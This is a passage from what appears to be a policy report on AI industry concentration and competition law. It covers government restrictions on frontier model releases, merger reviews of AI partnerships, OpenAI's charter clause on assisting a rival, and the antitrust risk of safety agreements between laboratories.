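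The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* reported that Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June in exchange for security commitments. By then OpenAI had agreed, at the government's request, to limit its release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners. It received approval for a broad launch on 8 July. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that such steps amount to licensing without a law. The administration reportedly finished its "voluntary framework" in early August but did not publish it. Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that it was still unclear in October which models the framework covered.

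These events show that a government can stop a frontier model in an evening. Having few developers contributed little to that speed. Anthropic ran both models on computers it controlled and could switch them off regardless of who else was in the market, and officials could have sent ten letters almost as quickly as one. Having few developers probably did make it easier for the government to manage without rules. A government can settle releases with three companies in private conversations, but with thirty it would soon need written criteria. Cato Institute (2026) considers this informal control worse than formal licensing because companies can hardly trace or dispute a decision.

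### Capture, dependence and the loss of comparison

A regulator is captured when it comes to serve the firms it oversees. Karpf expects this to happen to evaluators who work inside a laboratory for a fraction of its salaries, because they will either be outmatched or apply for a job there. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. It also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Government has similar problems. Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the British prime minister, took a global lobbying role at Anthropic while intending to remain chair of ARIA, a public research funder. The chair of the House of Commons science committee called this "a clear conflict of interest" in a letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026).

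Concentration makes capture more likely because experts have fewer places to work, and falling out with one company can shut them out of a large part of their field. Yet METR took no payment from Anthropic beyond free use of its models, and it criticised the company's risk reports in print twice in 2026. Many small firms can also capture a regulator by lobbying together. In the worked example, ten developers would carry a lower risk of catastrophe than three only if capture more than tripled each developer's risk, and nobody has measured whether it does.

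A company may also become too important to punish. Anthropic was preparing to list its shares and was valued at over $900 billion when the June order arrived, according to Fortune (2026). The government acted anyway, which counts against this objection. But Rozenshtein notes that the government wanted a quick settlement, because a long ban could shake confidence in the whole American industry. If three equal developers serve the market, banning one leaves a third of all users needing a replacement, compared with a tenth if there are ten. Narrow penalties reduce this problem. Commerce stopped two models and left Anthropic's others running, and a regulator could also halt a single training run.

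With one developer, a regulator also loses the chance to compare developers, which is a serious objection to a monopoly. METR's main measurement was an index of benchmark scores, on which Anthropic's progress since October 2025 was 1.9 times its earlier rate. When METR added other developers' models, the figure fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny gives METR's two possible explanations, which are that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than others. If Anthropic had been the only developer, METR would have had only the 1.9 figure and no reason to question it. The objection to having four developers instead of ten is weak, because four are enough for useful comparisons. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in one exercise.

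### Political power and developers outside the list

Whoever controls three companies may control most of the world's advanced AI. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration that gives one party's national committee early access to a model before an election but refuses the other's, or that holds back one company's release while clearing a competitor's. The James Madison Institute warns that officials who control a laboratory's access to revenue can extract concessions. More developers would make such favours less valuable, because there would be more substitutes for any company an administration held back.

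The Center for American Progress still wants the executive to be able to restrict a dangerous model temporarily, subject to disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional override. Those safeguards would restrain officials but not the companies' owners, whose influence grows with their share of the technology. Competition policy is the more direct way to limit that influence.

A national list also leaves out foreign developers and anyone who runs an open-weight model. According to *Lessons Being Learned with Fable*, critics of the June ban named China's Kimi 2.7 among the models with similar capabilities. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that once a model's weights are public, export controls work only at certain chokepoints. In the worked example, cutting the national list from ten developers to three lowers the yearly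 chance of a failure somewhere from 18 to 6 percent. If ten more developers operate beyond the regulator's reach, the same cut lowers it from 33 to 23 percent.

Overseeing the leading developers is still useful in that world. Their models are some months ahead, so testing them gives early warning of what open models will soon be able to do, and governments can use the time to repair vulnerable software. But this benefit comes from inspecting whichever developers are ahead, and it doesn't require there to be only a few of them.

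### When small numbers help

Having fewer developers to oversee helps a regulator that already has inspection powers. A statute should entitle the regulator to examine unreleased models, compute records and the full evidence behind a risk report, and to brief legislators in confidence. The regulator, not the company, should decide what to remove before publication. Under such a law, Byrne's committee could have learned what METR saw without the company's rivals learning it too.

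An overseer also needs expertise of its own. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) accepts that evaluators should understand how tests go wrong and should hold no equity in the company. The June order did little to build that expertise inside government. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* observes that the order put the Treasury in charge of a new clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities and gave only consulting roles to the offices that hold much of the government's cyber knowledge. Saif Khan, a former Biden administration adviser quoted by PYMNTS, said there had been "no hiring of experts". A levy on developers could fund salaries high enough to keep inspectors.

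Penalties must also be credible, so courts would have to uphold them and the government would have to be able to accept the consequences of using them. The June order to Anthropic is a poor example to follow. Harvard Law Review doubts that export law fits access to a running model, and Just Security argues that courts would quickly block a compulsory permit system that lacked a plausible basis in statute. A law with published criteria, a fast appeal and escalating penalties would give a company less hope of waiting out a dispute.

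A regulator with all of this could probably oversee ten developers as well as three, if it could hire enough people. Without it, a merger would leave the regulator with fewer companies to ask and no better means of getting an answer. An authority reviewing a deal should therefore give little weight to a promise of easier oversight. It should give more weight to the risk that a single failure anywhere could be catastrophic, but only if the deal would remove a place where one could happen, which it may not do if the merged company keeps both laboratories running.

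## Reviewing mergers, investments and partnerships

An authority reviewing a deal must decide whether it is a merger, how it could harm competition, whether any benefits outweigh the harm, and what remedy would be enough. Most reviews of AI deals since 2023 addressed only the first question. Legislators wrote merger law mainly for takeovers, but large technology companies have mostly bought minority stakes in developers and signed long contracts with them.

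### When a partnership counts as a merger

US law has the widest reach. Section 7 of the Clayton Act covers the purchase of any part of a company's shares or assets if the effect may be to reduce competition substantially. The buyer need not gain control, though the section exempts shares held only as an investment. EU merger law applies only if the companies have enough turnover and one gains lasting control over another, meaning decisive influence over its strategy. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can review a deal that gives one company "material influence" over another's policy, which is less than control. The law firm Weil notes that the AI cases gave the CMA a chance to consider when contracts, as well as shareholdings, can provide this influence.

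The CMA can also review a deal only if it has a link to the UK. In 2024, this meant that the target had UK turnover above £70 million, or that the two companies together supplied at least a quarter of some product in the UK and the deal increased their share. Parliament raised the turnover threshold to £100 million, effective January 2025, and added a test that lets the CMA review a deal if one company has a third of a UK market and £350 million in UK turnover, even if the two companies don't compete. A large cloud company that buys a small developer could meet that test.

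The CMA opened its investigation into Microsoft and OpenAI in December 2023, weeks after OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive and then reinstated him. Microsoft may have helped secure his return, so the CMA examined whether Microsoft's influence over OpenAI had become control. The CMA's *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025) describes Microsoft as OpenAI's largest investor, with an exclusive licence to most of its intellectual property but no right to appoint a director. Microsoft had also been OpenAI's only supplier of computing power, but in January 2025 the companies loosened the supply terms, leaving Microsoft with a right of first refusal over most new capacity. In March the CMA decided that Microsoft had "a high level of material influence" but not control, so there was no new merger to review.

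The CMA believed Microsoft had probably held material influence over OpenAI since 2019. It saw no reason to investigate at the time because OpenAI sold nothing in the UK, and by 2023 the deadline for reviewing the 2019 change had passed. A partnership can therefore escape review if it is too small to examine at first and becomes important only after the deadline.

The inquiry took 15 months and dealt mainly with jurisdiction, according to Macfarlanes' *Open and shut*. A CMA director warned that the decision did not give the partnership a clean bill of health, ITPro's *The CMA just dropped its probe into the Microsoft–OpenAI deal* reports. The campaign group Foxglove said the CMA had been "defanged" and pointed to the government's call for regulators to support growth, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *Britain ends probe into Microsoft’s AI deal*. But the new supply terms are enough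 to explain the result, because they weakened the best evidence of control.

### Hiring a rival's team

In March 2024 Microsoft hired almost all the staff of Inflection, a developer of foundation models, and paid for a licence to its technology. It bought no shares, but the CMA's *Microsoft Corporation’s hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024) treats the arrangement as a merger. The test in British law is whether a company has taken over the activities of another business. The CMA reasoned that a model soon becomes obsolete without the people who develop it. With the team and the licence, Microsoft could continue Inflection's product plans. The CMA added that hiring a team with the right know-how might be a merger "even without further assets".

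The CMA found that Microsoft and Inflection together supplied more than a quarter of UK chatbots. It reached that share by counting ChatGPT as part of Microsoft's business, because of Microsoft's influence over OpenAI. Inflection added at most five percentage points. Microsoft's earlier investment in OpenAI therefore helped to bring its later deal with Inflection within the CMA's jurisdiction.

The CMA then cleared the deal because Inflection was a weak competitor. Its chatbot, Pi, was about as capable as many rivals and put more emphasis on emotional intelligence, but it had a very small share of visits and had not sustained its user growth. Competitors didn't see it as a serious threat and could have copied its features. No business customer that had considered Inflection's model saw a feature that made it more attractive than established products.

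The European Commission also regarded the Inflection deal as a merger, but it fell below the EU's turnover thresholds. Seven member states asked the Commission to take the case, then withdrew their requests in September 2024. The EU's highest court had just ruled, in a case about the gene-sequencing company Illumina, that a country cannot refer a merger it has no power to review itself.

| Deal | Authority and year | Decision | Main reason |
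|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and Mistral AI | CMA, 2024 | Not a merger | No material influence |
| Microsoft and OpenAI | European Commission, 2024 | Not a merger | No lasting control |
| Microsoft and Inflection | CMA, 2024 | Merger, cleared | Inflection was a weak competitor |
| Microsoft and Inflection | European Commission, 2024 | No review | Turnover too low; member states withdrew |
| Amazon and Anthropic | CMA, 2024 | Outside its powers | UK turnover and shares of supply too low |
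| Google and Anthropic | CMA, 2024 | Not a merger | No material influence |
| Microsoft and OpenAI | CMA, 2025 | Not a new merger | No move from influence to control |

Companies have kept using these structures. In December 2025 Nvidia agreed to license technology from Groq, a rival chip designer, and hire its leaders, reportedly for about $20 billion. The next month Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said the agency would examine whether companies were hiring teams to avoid merger review. The same month the British government, which was moving towards a narrower regime, consulted on defining "material influence" and "share of supply" more closely. This would help companies predict when the CMA might intervene, but it would also make it easier to design deals that fall just outside the definitions.

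Even an outright takeover can fall below a turnover threshold for merger review. Nvidia is buying Hugging Face, which may have too little European revenue to trigger an automatic EU review. Germany also considers the purchase price, so it could examine such a deal if the target does enough business there, and then refer it to the Commission. A price far above what current sales would justify suggests that the buyer values the target's future role in the market, so the British and EU rules would cover more AI deals if they also considered price.

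### How a partnership can harm competition

The CMA became more worried about AI partnerships as it learned more about them. Its first report, in September 2023, set out principles meant to "guide not force" the market, according to Linklaters' *Oops AI did it again*. By April 2024, Sarah Cardell, then its chief executive, was saying "we have real concerns", as reported in Computer Weekly's *CMA set to tackle interconnected web of strategic AI partnerships*. The CMA's update that month, *AI Foundation Models* (2024), counts more than 90 partnerships and investments involving Google, Apple, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia. It warns that such companies could restrict access to chips, data or expertise, steer customers towards their own or their partners' models, and use partnerships to neutralise possible rivals. The CMA is most concerned when a partner already controls an important input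 or route to customers, the model is highly capable, and one company gains influence over the other's development.

In July 2024 the heads of the EU, British and US competition authorities expressed similar fears in their *Joint statement on competition in generative AI foundation models and AI products* (Vestager, Cardell and colleagues, 2024). They promised to check whether investments were "sidestepping merger enforcement" and to closely scrutinise any claim that products must stop working together for the sake of privacy or security. The statement gave the authorities no new powers, and each continued to apply its own law.

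The FTC had the best access to the contracts because it could compel the companies to produce them. Its staff studied Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) cites public figures showing that Microsoft had invested $13.75 billion, Amazon $8 billion and Google $2.55 billion. The developers had to spend much of that money on their investors' cloud services. In return for cheaper computing, the investors received shares, revenue and varying consultation or exclusivity rights. Some contracts gave the cloud companies access to a partner's technology, finances and customer figures, although all three were building competing models.

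Staff identified three possible harms: less computing power and talent for other developers, higher costs for a developer that wants to change cloud company, and the use of a partner's secrets to build a rival product. They did not assess whether any partnership was illegal. Ferguson, then a commissioner, dissented from part of the report a few days before he became chairman. The law firm Troutman's *Cloud and Competition Policy* (2025) calls the report's significance under the Trump administration uncertain. The report remains useful as a record of the contracts' terms.

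A minority stake can also weaken competition even if it gives the investor no influence over the rival. Suppose a cloud company sells its own assistant and owns 30 percent of a rival developer. If it raises its price, some subscribers leave, and half of them go to the rival, which makes a profit of $12 a month on each. Through its shares, the cloud company gets back an average of 0.3 × 0.5 × $12 = $1.80 a month for every subscriber it loses. In general, an investor recovers s × d × m per lost customer, where s is its share of the rival's profits, d is the fraction of departing customers who choose the rival and m is the rival's profit on each. The same stake gives the investor much more reason to raise its price if the rival is its closest competitor than if it is a distant one, because d is larger.

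### Benefits and remedies

Companies may reply that their deal improves products or lowers costs. All three jurisdictions require them to prove that these benefits depend on the deal, that outsiders can verify them and that customers will receive enough of them. The CMA accepts that partnerships may be essential to the success of independent developers, who need computing power they can't afford to build. But a developer could buy computing power under an ordinary contract, so the cloud company would have to explain why it also needs exclusivity or access to the developer's plans.

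If the harm outweighs the benefits, the authority can block the deal, make the companies sell something or accept promises about their conduct. The remedy should match the harm:

- If an investor would profit from a rival's sales, it can sell its shares.
- If it would learn a rival's secrets, it can keep staff who see them away from its own models.
- If it could starve other developers of computing power, it can give up exclusivity or guarantee them access.

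The new supply terms between Microsoft and OpenAI had the effect of a remedy, although the CMA hadn't ordered them. But promises about conduct need years of monitoring, and these companies often rewrite their contracts. Selling a business needs less supervision, but if the sale includes model weights, the seller could keep a copy, and thieves could steal one from a buyer with poor security. A competition authority should ask a safety agency to vet both the transfer and the buyer. If the authority orders the companies to stay separate during the review, it should let their security teams keep warning each other about attacks.

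### Whether safety can save a harmful merger

Safety can already count in a merger review when customers value it. If two developers compete to sell the more secure model, a merger between them could reduce quality in the ordinary antitrust sense. The companies could also argue that combining their security teams would give customers a better product. A merger is harder to assess if it would raise prices but lower the risk of a catastrophe that would mostly harm people who aren't customers.

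US courts are unlikely to accept that exchange. In *Philadelphia National Bank* (1963), the Supreme Court refused to let benefits in one market justify a loss of competition in another. It said a harmful merger was not saved because "on some ultimate reckoning of social or economic debits and credits" it might do good. Section 7 protects competition in any affected market, and the Court thought judges had neither the mandate nor the ability to decide which group should lose so that another could gain. Once courts accepted one social benefit, companies would cite others, such as jobs or national prestige.

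Even benefits to a merging company's own customers have rarely helped it defend a merger. St. Luke's, an Idaho hospital group, bought a large medical practice. The trial judge believed the deal would improve patient care but still ordered the group to undo it, because the group would dominate primary care in one town and could raise prices. The appeal court agreed in 2015. AI developers would have a harder case, because the benefits they relied on would be less certain and would go largely to people outside the market.

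Congress can change the test, as it did for banks three years after *Philadelphia National Bank*, when it let authorities approve a merger if meeting the community's needs clearly outweighed the loss of competition. It has passed no such law for AI. If the federal agencies decline to sue, a state or an injured private party still could, so companies couldn't rely on a friendly administration alone.

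The European Commission's 2004 merger guidelines allow for efficiencies, but these should in principle benefit customers in the same market that the merger would harm. A member state may restrict a merger that the Commission has cleared in order to protect public security, but it cannot use public security to allow one that the Commission has prohibited. When the Commission began revising its guidelines in 2025, it asked how security and defence should count, which gives developers a chance to make arguments about AI risk.

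British law is more flexible. The CMA may consider lower prices, better quality or more innovation in any UK market, not only the one the merger harms. But the benefits must still go to customers, and people harmed by an AI-assisted attack may never have been customers. Ministers have wider powers. They can intervene on grounds set out in statute and can add new grounds with Parliament's approval.

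They did this in 2008, when Lloyds wanted to buy HBOS, a failing bank. The competition authority expected a substantial loss of competition, but the government added financial stability to the list and approved the merger. The combined bank took about £20 billion of public money, and the European Commission later made it sell hundreds of branches as a condition of that aid. The government may have prevented a worse crisis, but it created a larger bank that it could not allow to fail. A minister who approved a merger of AI developers on safety grounds could become dependent on the merged company in the same way.

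### What a safety defence would have to prove

A rough calculation shows both the appeal and the weakness of the defence. OpenAI and Anthropic together had annualized revenue of about $151 billion in late November 2026. If a merger let them raise prices by 5 percent without losing customers, customers would pay about $7.5 billion more a year. If a catastrophe would cost $10 trillion, the merger would break even if it cut the yearly chance of catastrophe by 0.075 percentage points, or about 1 in 1,300.

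Nobody can measure that chance so precisely. The companies could always claim a large enough reduction, and their opponents could just as easily claim an equal increase. An authority that accepted such estimates would have no principled way to refuse any merger between frontier developers.

It seems wrong for officials to ignore a merger's effect on AI risk altogether, because that may be its most important effect. They can at least test the steps by which the merger is supposed to make the world safer. They should ask whether the developers could get the same benefit without merging, for example by publishing their safety research or licensing a security tool. They should also compare the companies' plans from before the deal with what they now promise, including testing time and the share of compute used for safety. A budget the board approved before anyone proposed the merger is better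 evidence than a forecast written for the review.

A merger's effect on other developers matters as much as its effect on the merging pair. In the race models, combining two followers can shrink the leader's advantage and make the leader less careful. If the companies say that one laboratory is safer than two, they should commit to closing one and explain what will happen to its model weights and staff. Their promises would also have to bind the merged company for years, be checkable by a safety regulator, and carry a penalty large enough to deter the company from breaking them.

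A competition authority has little expertise in AI safety. It could ask a safety agency for a public opinion, but an elected government should make the final decision on how to weigh prices against catastrophic risk, under a law written for that purpose. Until such a law exists, an authority should consider safety when choosing between remedies, but should not approve a harmful merger because of it.

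### OpenAI's promise to help a rival

OpenAI's 2018 charter promises that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) before OpenAI does, OpenAI will "stop competing with and start assisting this project". OpenAI would settle the details case by case, but a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. OpenAI wanted to prevent a race late in AGI's development that left no time for precautions.

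Whether the promise would pass review depends on how OpenAI kept it:

| What OpenAI does | Legal treatment | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Stops developing frontier models by its own decision | A company may leave a market | Lawful |
| Publishes its safety methods for everyone | No merger | Lawful |
| Transfers its research team and a licence to its models | Possible merger in all three jurisdictions | Probably fails if the recipient is a leading rival |
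| Merges with the other developer | Merger in all three jurisdictions | Probably fails if the other is a leading rival |
| Agrees with the rival to stop competing | Agreement between competitors | Subject to the rules on such agreements |

The transfer resembles the Inflection deal, but that deal was cleared because Inflection was a weak competitor. A project likely to reach artificial general intelligence within two years would be one of the strongest in the industry. OpenAI's announcement that the trigger had been met would be evidence of that strength, and so would weaken the case for allowing its merger.

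If Anthropic were the recipient, combining ChatGPT and Claude would raise the concentration index by about 423 points, based on the August 2025 consumer shares pleaded in *Bryant*. That is more than four times the rise needed for the US presumption of harm. The two companies have also competed closely in other ways. Reuters' *Anthropic v. OpenAI* (2026) suggests that generative AI might not have boomed so quickly without their rivalry.

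OpenAI might argue that the transfer would remove no competitor because it was leaving the market anyway. Merger law does compare a deal with what would happen without it. But an authority would ask whether another buyer could keep OpenAI's team and models in competition, and a company that wants to help only the safest project has ruled out that buyer. OpenAI's own statements would also count against it. In *People must remain in control of the future* (November 2026), OpenAI wrote that competition "gives people choice, and helps prevent a concentration of power".

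A merger of all the leading laboratories would have even less chance of passing merger review. In October 2026 Altman told OpenAI's staff about three proposals for developing AI safely, according to The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI*. One would merge the largest laboratories into a single body that supplied models to cooperating countries, according to *奥特曼曝出SI三大终局！最强AI只剩一家，否则熔掉全世界GPU* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元. Altman reportedly seemed to prefer an international inspectorate. Under the US merger guidelines, efficiencies cannot justify a merger that may create a monopoly, so the American laboratories would need an act of Congress to merge. In November 2023 OpenAI's board approached Anthropic about a merger, and Dario Amodei declined.

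OpenAI has not formally withdrawn its promise to step aside, and the charter is still on its website. But the five principles that Altman (2026) set out in April 2026, in *Our principles*, don't mention stepping aside. Altman foresees only periods of working with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing*, concludes that OpenAI will no longer step aside, and in June OpenAI (2026) described the five new principles as the guide to its work. This is strong evidence that the clause no longer guides the company, though Altman also promised to be open about changes of principle and has not announced this one.

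Outsiders would struggle to enforce the clause because it names no beneficiary and leaves the terms to later agreements. OpenAI's 2025 restructuring may provide a firmer basis for a similar decision. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group, reports that the attorneys general of California and Delaware required directors to consider only the company's mission when deciding on safety and security. The board could cite that duty to justify holding back while a safer rival went ahead, but it would first have to agree that the rival was safer. In November 2026, Altman said he did not know whether Anthropic's AI development was safe (Katz, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He Doesn't Know if Anthropic's AI Development Is Safe*).

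## Judging an agreement between rivals made in the name of safety

Felstead points out that if OpenAI kept its promise to assist a safer rival, the rival would probably have to consent. The two companies would then be making a horizontal agreement, which is an agreement between competitors. The law on such agreements is much stricter than the law on what one company does alone. It also applies when laboratories swap incident reports, test each other's models or pledge to slow down, but the legal risk differs greatly among these activities.

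Companies that misjudge whether an agreement is legal can face severe penalties. In the United States, injured customers can sue for three times their losses, and people who take part in an outright cartel risk up to ten years in prison. The European Commission can fine a company up to 10 percent of its worldwide turnover. Hua and Belfield (2021) note in *AI & Antitrust* that private claims can far exceed the fine.

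### The American test, step by step

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, passed in 1890, bans every contract, combination or conspiracy in restraint of trade. Any contract restrains somebody, so courts read this as a ban on unreasonable restraints. They take a case in steps:

1. The court looks for an agreement between independent companies. Without one, section 1 does not apply.
2. It checks whether the agreement is of a kind that is always illegal, such as fixing prices, dividing up customers or restricting output. Under this per se rule, the companies lose without any inquiry into the agreement's effects.
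3. Other agreements usually fall under the rule of reason. The plaintiff must show harm to competition. Direct proof would be higher prices, lower output or worse quality. Indirect proof would be that the companies have market power and that the agreement is likely to do harm.
4. The companies must then show that the agreement also helps competition, for example by making a better product possible.
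5. The plaintiff can still win by showing that a less restrictive arrangement would bring the same benefit. If there is none, the court weighs the harm against the benefit.

An agreement need not be written or even spoken. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2025), filed in a lawsuit over news organisations' joint work against misinformation, cites rulings that a "wink and a nod" can be enough and that a trade association's rules count as agreements among its members. But similar behaviour alone is not an agreement. If OpenAI pauses training and Anthropic then decides for its own reasons to pause too, neither has broken section 1.

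A public offer to pause if rivals do the same is riskier. In 2006 the FTC acted against Valassis, a printer of newspaper coupon inserts, for signaling on a call with investors how it would raise prices if its only rival cooperated. The FTC relied on a separate ban on unfair methods of competition, under which an invitation to collude can be illegal even if nobody accepts it.

Courts sometimes decline to apply the per se rule to an output restriction because they have too little experience of the arrangement, or because the product cannot exist without some cooperation, as a sports league needs common rules. AI developers could hardly use the second reason, since they already sell models without any such agreement. The first is more promising, because judges have little experience of agreements to slow research for safety.

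Some agreements get a shorter version of the rule of reason. In *Indiana Federation of Dentists* (1986), dentists had agreed to withhold patients' X-rays from insurers, which wanted them to check claims. The Supreme Court saw the harm without an elaborate study of the market and left the dentists to justify the restraint. The U.S. Department of Justice would apply the shorter version to rivals that jointly fix the features of their products, but would give a voluntary standard the full analysis as long as each company stays free to sell products that do not meet it. In AI, a common test is a standard, whereas a joint promise to withhold a capability looks more like the dentists' agreement.

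### Why danger was no defence for the engineers

In 1964 the National Society of Professional Engineers adopted a rule against competitive bidding. Its members, 69,000 by the time of the case, could not discuss fees until a client had chosen an engineer. The society argued that price competition would lead engineers to do inferior work, making bridges and buildings dangerous. The government sued in 1972, and the trial court ruled against the society without deciding whether bidding led to unsafe work.

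The U.S. Supreme Court upheld that approach in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The Court accepted that competition might lead some suppliers to sell defective products, but did not think this mattered, because Congress had assumed that competition generally improves safety as well as price, and judges could not reconsider that choice for one industry. Cars, drugs, food and aircraft parts can all kill people, so an exception for dangerous products would be "tantamount to a repeal of the statute". Under the rule of reason, a court considers an agreement's effects on competition, and anyone who thinks an industry would be safer without competition must ask Congress for an exemption.

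The decision leaves room for other safety measures. An engineer acting alone may refuse to bid, and a client may pay more for careful work. Professional rules can also improve competition, for instance by preventing deception, and the society remained free to ask for a narrower rule against deceptively low bids. In a footnote, the Court noted that judges had upheld some limits on how companies market a product when those limits served safety and did not harm competition. Its example was *Tripoli v. Wella*, in which a manufacturer had stopped a wholesaler from selling professional hair products to the public. The case is weak support for AI developers that want to restrict each other, because Wella was controlling the distribution of its own goods.

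Product standards have a better defence. If several laboratories adopt the same test for whether a model leaks confidential data and publish the scores, customers can compare models on a quality they could not see before, so the standard strengthens competition. If the laboratories instead agree not to sell models with low scores, because customers would otherwise buy cheap and dangerous ones, they are repeating the engineers' argument.

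Companies can also use a safety standard to shut out a competing product. In *Allied Tube* (1988), the Supreme Court ruled against makers of steel conduit, the tubing that protects electrical wires, who had recruited people to join a fire-safety association and vote to keep plastic conduit out of its model code. The steel makers had argued that plastic was a fire hazard. An AI standard written by the leading developers would face the same suspicion if it excluded open-weight models or if only companies with enormous computing budgets could meet it.

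### Article 101 and its British counterpart

Article 101(1) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements between companies that may affect trade between member states and that have the object or effect of restricting competition. It also covers decisions by trade associations and "concerted practices", in which companies knowingly cooperate, without a formal agreement, instead of facing the risks of competition. Point (b) lists agreements that limit or control production, markets, technical development or investment. A joint cap on training runs could fall under several of these at once.

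Some agreements, called restrictions by object, are so harmful by nature that the Commission need not prove any effect. Hua and Belfield's examples are fixing prices, limiting output and paying a competitor to delay a product. For other agreements, the Commission must study what happened, or would happen, in the market. Companies can break the law even if they never carry out the agreement.

Article 101(3) exempts an agreement that meets four conditions:

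1. It improves production or distribution, or promotes technical or economic progress.
2. Consumers receive a fair share of the benefit.
3. Every restriction is indispensable to achieving the benefit.
4. The companies do not eliminate competition for a substantial part of the products concerned.

The companies must prove all four conditions. They have to explain how the agreement produces each benefit, how large the benefit is and why they could not have achieved it separately. In theory even a restriction by object can qualify, but Hua and Belfield consider this difficult. Companies that contribute different skills have a better chance than companies that only stop duplicating each other's work.

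Hua and Belfield also mention *Wouters* (2002), in which the EU's highest court allowed the Dutch bar to forbid partnerships between lawyers and accountants because the rule was reasonably necessary for the proper practice of law. Such a rule falls outside Article 101(1). AI developers would find it hard to rely on this case because the Dutch bar had public powers to regulate its members, and because the court confirmed in 2023 that the *Wouters* approach does not cover restrictions by object.

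British law began as a copy. The Competition Act 1998 contains the same prohibition, including the words about technical development, and the same four conditions. The main differences are:

- Since Brexit, British courts and the CMA may depart from older EU rulings in some circumstances, and newer ones do not bind them.
- Since January 2025, the prohibition has covered agreements carried out abroad if they are likely to have an immediate, substantial and foreseeable effect on trade in the UK. A pact between Californian laboratories could qualify.
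- Individuals can go to prison for up to five years for some cartels, including agreements to limit supply or production. They commit no offence if they publish the details in the required form before carrying out the agreement, though their companies may still have to pay a fine.
- In guidance from 2023, the CMA counts benefits to all UK consumers when it assesses agreements to fight climate change. It has not extended this generous approach to AI safety.

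### Three agreements about cleaner machines

In January 1969 the Justice Department sued America's four main carmakers and their trade association, accusing them of conspiring to eliminate competition in developing and installing pollution controls and in buying related patents. According to Time, the department claimed that the carmakers had acted only after companies outside the industry had developed similar devices. The carmakers denied wrongdoing, and Chrysler warned that the case would discourage joint work on pollution.

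The case ended in a settlement, so no court decided who was right. According to the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California in *United States v. Automobile Manufacturers Ass'n* (1970), a grand jury sat for 18 months without issuing an indictment, and the parties then negotiated for eight months. The carmakers accepted court-ordered limits in October 1969 but admitted nothing. States and cities wanted an admission, which would have helped them claim damages. A court later dismissed follow-on suits by 22 states and others, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *In re Multidistrict Vehicle Air Pollution* (1976).

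The settlement is more useful to AI developers for its terms than as a precedent. The original decree barred the carmakers from sharing confidential emissions technology and from presenting a united front to regulators, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *United States v. Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association of the United States, Inc* (1982). The U.S. District Court for the Central District of California's *Modified Final Judgment* (1982) relaxed these limits, letting the carmakers do lawful joint research and file joint statements with regulators. They still could not agree to delay a device, to restrain each other's decisions about installation dates or to stop anyone from filing a separate statement. Laboratories could write the same limits into a joint research contract, so that each stays free to adopt a safeguard early and to tell a regulator that it disagrees.

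In July 2021, the European Commission fined Volkswagen about €502 million and BMW about €373 million for a similar agreement. All three German carmakers involved admitted taking part, but Daimler escaped a fine of about €727 million because it had revealed the cartel. From 2009 to 2014, the companies had met to discuss a system that cleans diesel exhaust by injecting a liquid called AdBlue. They agreed on the size of the AdBlue tanks and on how far a car should travel between refills, and they assured each other that none would clean exhaust much better than the law required.

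This was the Commission's first cartel decision based only on a limit to technical development, with no price fixing or division of customers. The carmakers' offence was agreeing not to compete to do better than emissions law required, though the agreement itself broke no emissions limit. The Commission accepted other parts of their cooperation, including a standard filler neck for the tank and joint work on dosing software. The CMA took a similar approach in April 2025, when it fined ten carmakers and two trade bodies more than £77 million, partly because manufacturers had agreed not to advertise that their cars were more recyclable than the law required.

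In a decision dated 1999, the European Commission granted an exemption to an agreement among washing-machine makers. Members of the European appliance association CECED, with more than 95 percent of European sales, had agreed to stop making and importing the least efficient machines. The Commission found that this restricted competition because it removed some cheaper machines from the shops and ended competition over one feature. But buyers would recover the higher price through lower electricity bills within 9 to 40 months, and the environmental benefits to society were more than seven times the extra cost. The Commission thought those wider benefits would have been enough even if buyers had saved nothing. It also found that information campaigns alone would not have worked as well, and the manufacturers still competed on price, brand and performance.

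Both groups of carmakers were accused of holding back a safeguard, whereas the washing-machine makers withdrew a harmful product. An agreement to slow AI would share the washing-machine makers' purpose, but it would restrict technical development, as the German carmakers' agreement did. Its benefit would also be much harder to measure, because the Commission could look up a washing machine's electricity use, but there is no such figure for the catastrophic risk that a three-month pause removes.

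### AI cooperation from low to high legal risk

Legal risk rises as developers give up more freedom to decide what to build and when to sell it. The table ranks five kinds of cooperation on that basis.

| Cooperation | Likely US treatment | Likely EU and UK treatment | What would raise the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing threat and incident information | Rule of reason; probably lawful | Probably lawful | Details of prices, launches or unreleased models |
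| Joint testing | Rule of reason; probably lawful | Probably lawful as joint research | Results that reach product teams |
| Common evaluation standards | Rule of reason if voluntary | Probably lawful if open to all | Excluding rivals, or agreeing not to exceed the standard |
| Common release thresholds | Uncertain; perhaps the short analysis | Probably needs to meet the four conditions | A binding promise with penalties |
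| Agreed limits on training or pace | Serious risk of per se illegality | Probably a restriction by object | Secrecy, no end date, or no link to a specific danger |

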